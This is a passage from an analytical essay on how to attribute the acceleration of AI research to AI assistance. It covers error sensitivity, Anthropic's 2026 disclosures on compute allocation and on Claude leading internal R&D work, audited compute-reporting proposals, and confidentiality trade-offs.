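| Training and research compute | 0.19 to 0.35 |

Better staff figures would add little because labour has a low weight in this example and its growth is already fairly well known. Better training compute figures would help most because training compute has a weight of 1. The table probably understates their advantage, since they would also make the exchange rate between index points and effective compute more accurate. A 10% error in that rate would change the estimate of AI assistance by about 0.2.

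The order is different in the dispute over Anthropic, because METR had already seen the company's training compute. By Tadepalli's reasoning, AI's share of the acceleration could be from 44% to 80%, depending on how strongly research compute responded. Figures for research compute at three dates would therefore narrow the disagreement more than any other item on the list.

Knowing AI labour's share of research spending would also help to estimate how much AI progress raises research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the percentage gain in research effort from one extra index point is that share multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. They put γ at 15% to 30% per index point. If AI labour were a tenth of research spending, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, well below the 9% implied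 by the survey of Anthropic's engineers. Reaching the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration would take a share of at least half. The range for γ is shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, but a great advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on a residual.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

The measurements Anthropic published in September 2026 cover compute allocation, AI's role in the company's research, and its oversight of AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

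According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, and compute for safety classifiers.

These percentages are of little use for attribution because they come from a single snapshot and even a change in the division would hardly matter. If safety's share of R&D compute doubled from 6% to 12% in a year, compute for other research would grow by 0.07 less than the total, and at a weight of 0.45 that would change the estimate of AI assistance by 0.03.

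Anthropic's measure of AI's role is closer to what Cunningham and colleagues want. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records and had Claude judge how much of each kind of work AI did. The share of work that AI leads isn't the same as its contribution to progress, because AI may take over the easiest tasks first, and the measure doesn't show how much longer people would have needed for them.

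### Audited compute reports and confidentiality

Proposals for slowing AI development might lead to a more useful disclosure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, convert all chip-hours to a common unit, and publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks. The reports would list research, serving customers, and idle chips separately. Each report would include an estimated error rate and explain how the company converted between chips, and an outside auditor would verify the reports.

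Dean and Larsen designed the reports to show whether a company was really slowing down, so using them for attribution would require some changes. The reports' published category for capabilities research combines experiments, final training runs and internal AI agents, which the accounts treat as three different inputs. The underlying logs would contain enough detail to separate them.

They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Suppose this means six percentage points of total compute, and suppose research takes 64% of the total at both the start and end of a year. In the worst case, the reported share would be six points too low at one end and six too high at the other, so the estimate of research compute's growth would be off by ln(70/58), or 0.19. With a weight of 0.45 on research compute, the estimate for AI assistance would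 be off by at most 0.08.

Companies object that figures like these would help their competitors, and Anthropic gave the same reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. The objection has some merit, because a rival that saw experiment compute broken down by area could tell which lines of research a laboratory found promising.

Attribution requires only growth rates, so a laboratory could set its research compute in October 2025 to 100 and publish later figures on that scale, without disclosing the total or the breakdown. Publishing a range would also help. If a laboratory reported only that its research compute had grown between 3x and 5x, the uncertainty this input adds to the estimate of AI assistance would span 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the proxies listed earlier.

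*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for metrics on AI's role in research, suggests sharing some sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors. An auditor could also use confidential records to check public estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which cover the compute that five leading developers use, whether they own or rent it. An auditor with access to all five companies' records could publish the typical error without revealing any one company's compute. With only five companies, the estimate of the error variance would be rough, but it would be based on the secretive developers whose records matter most.
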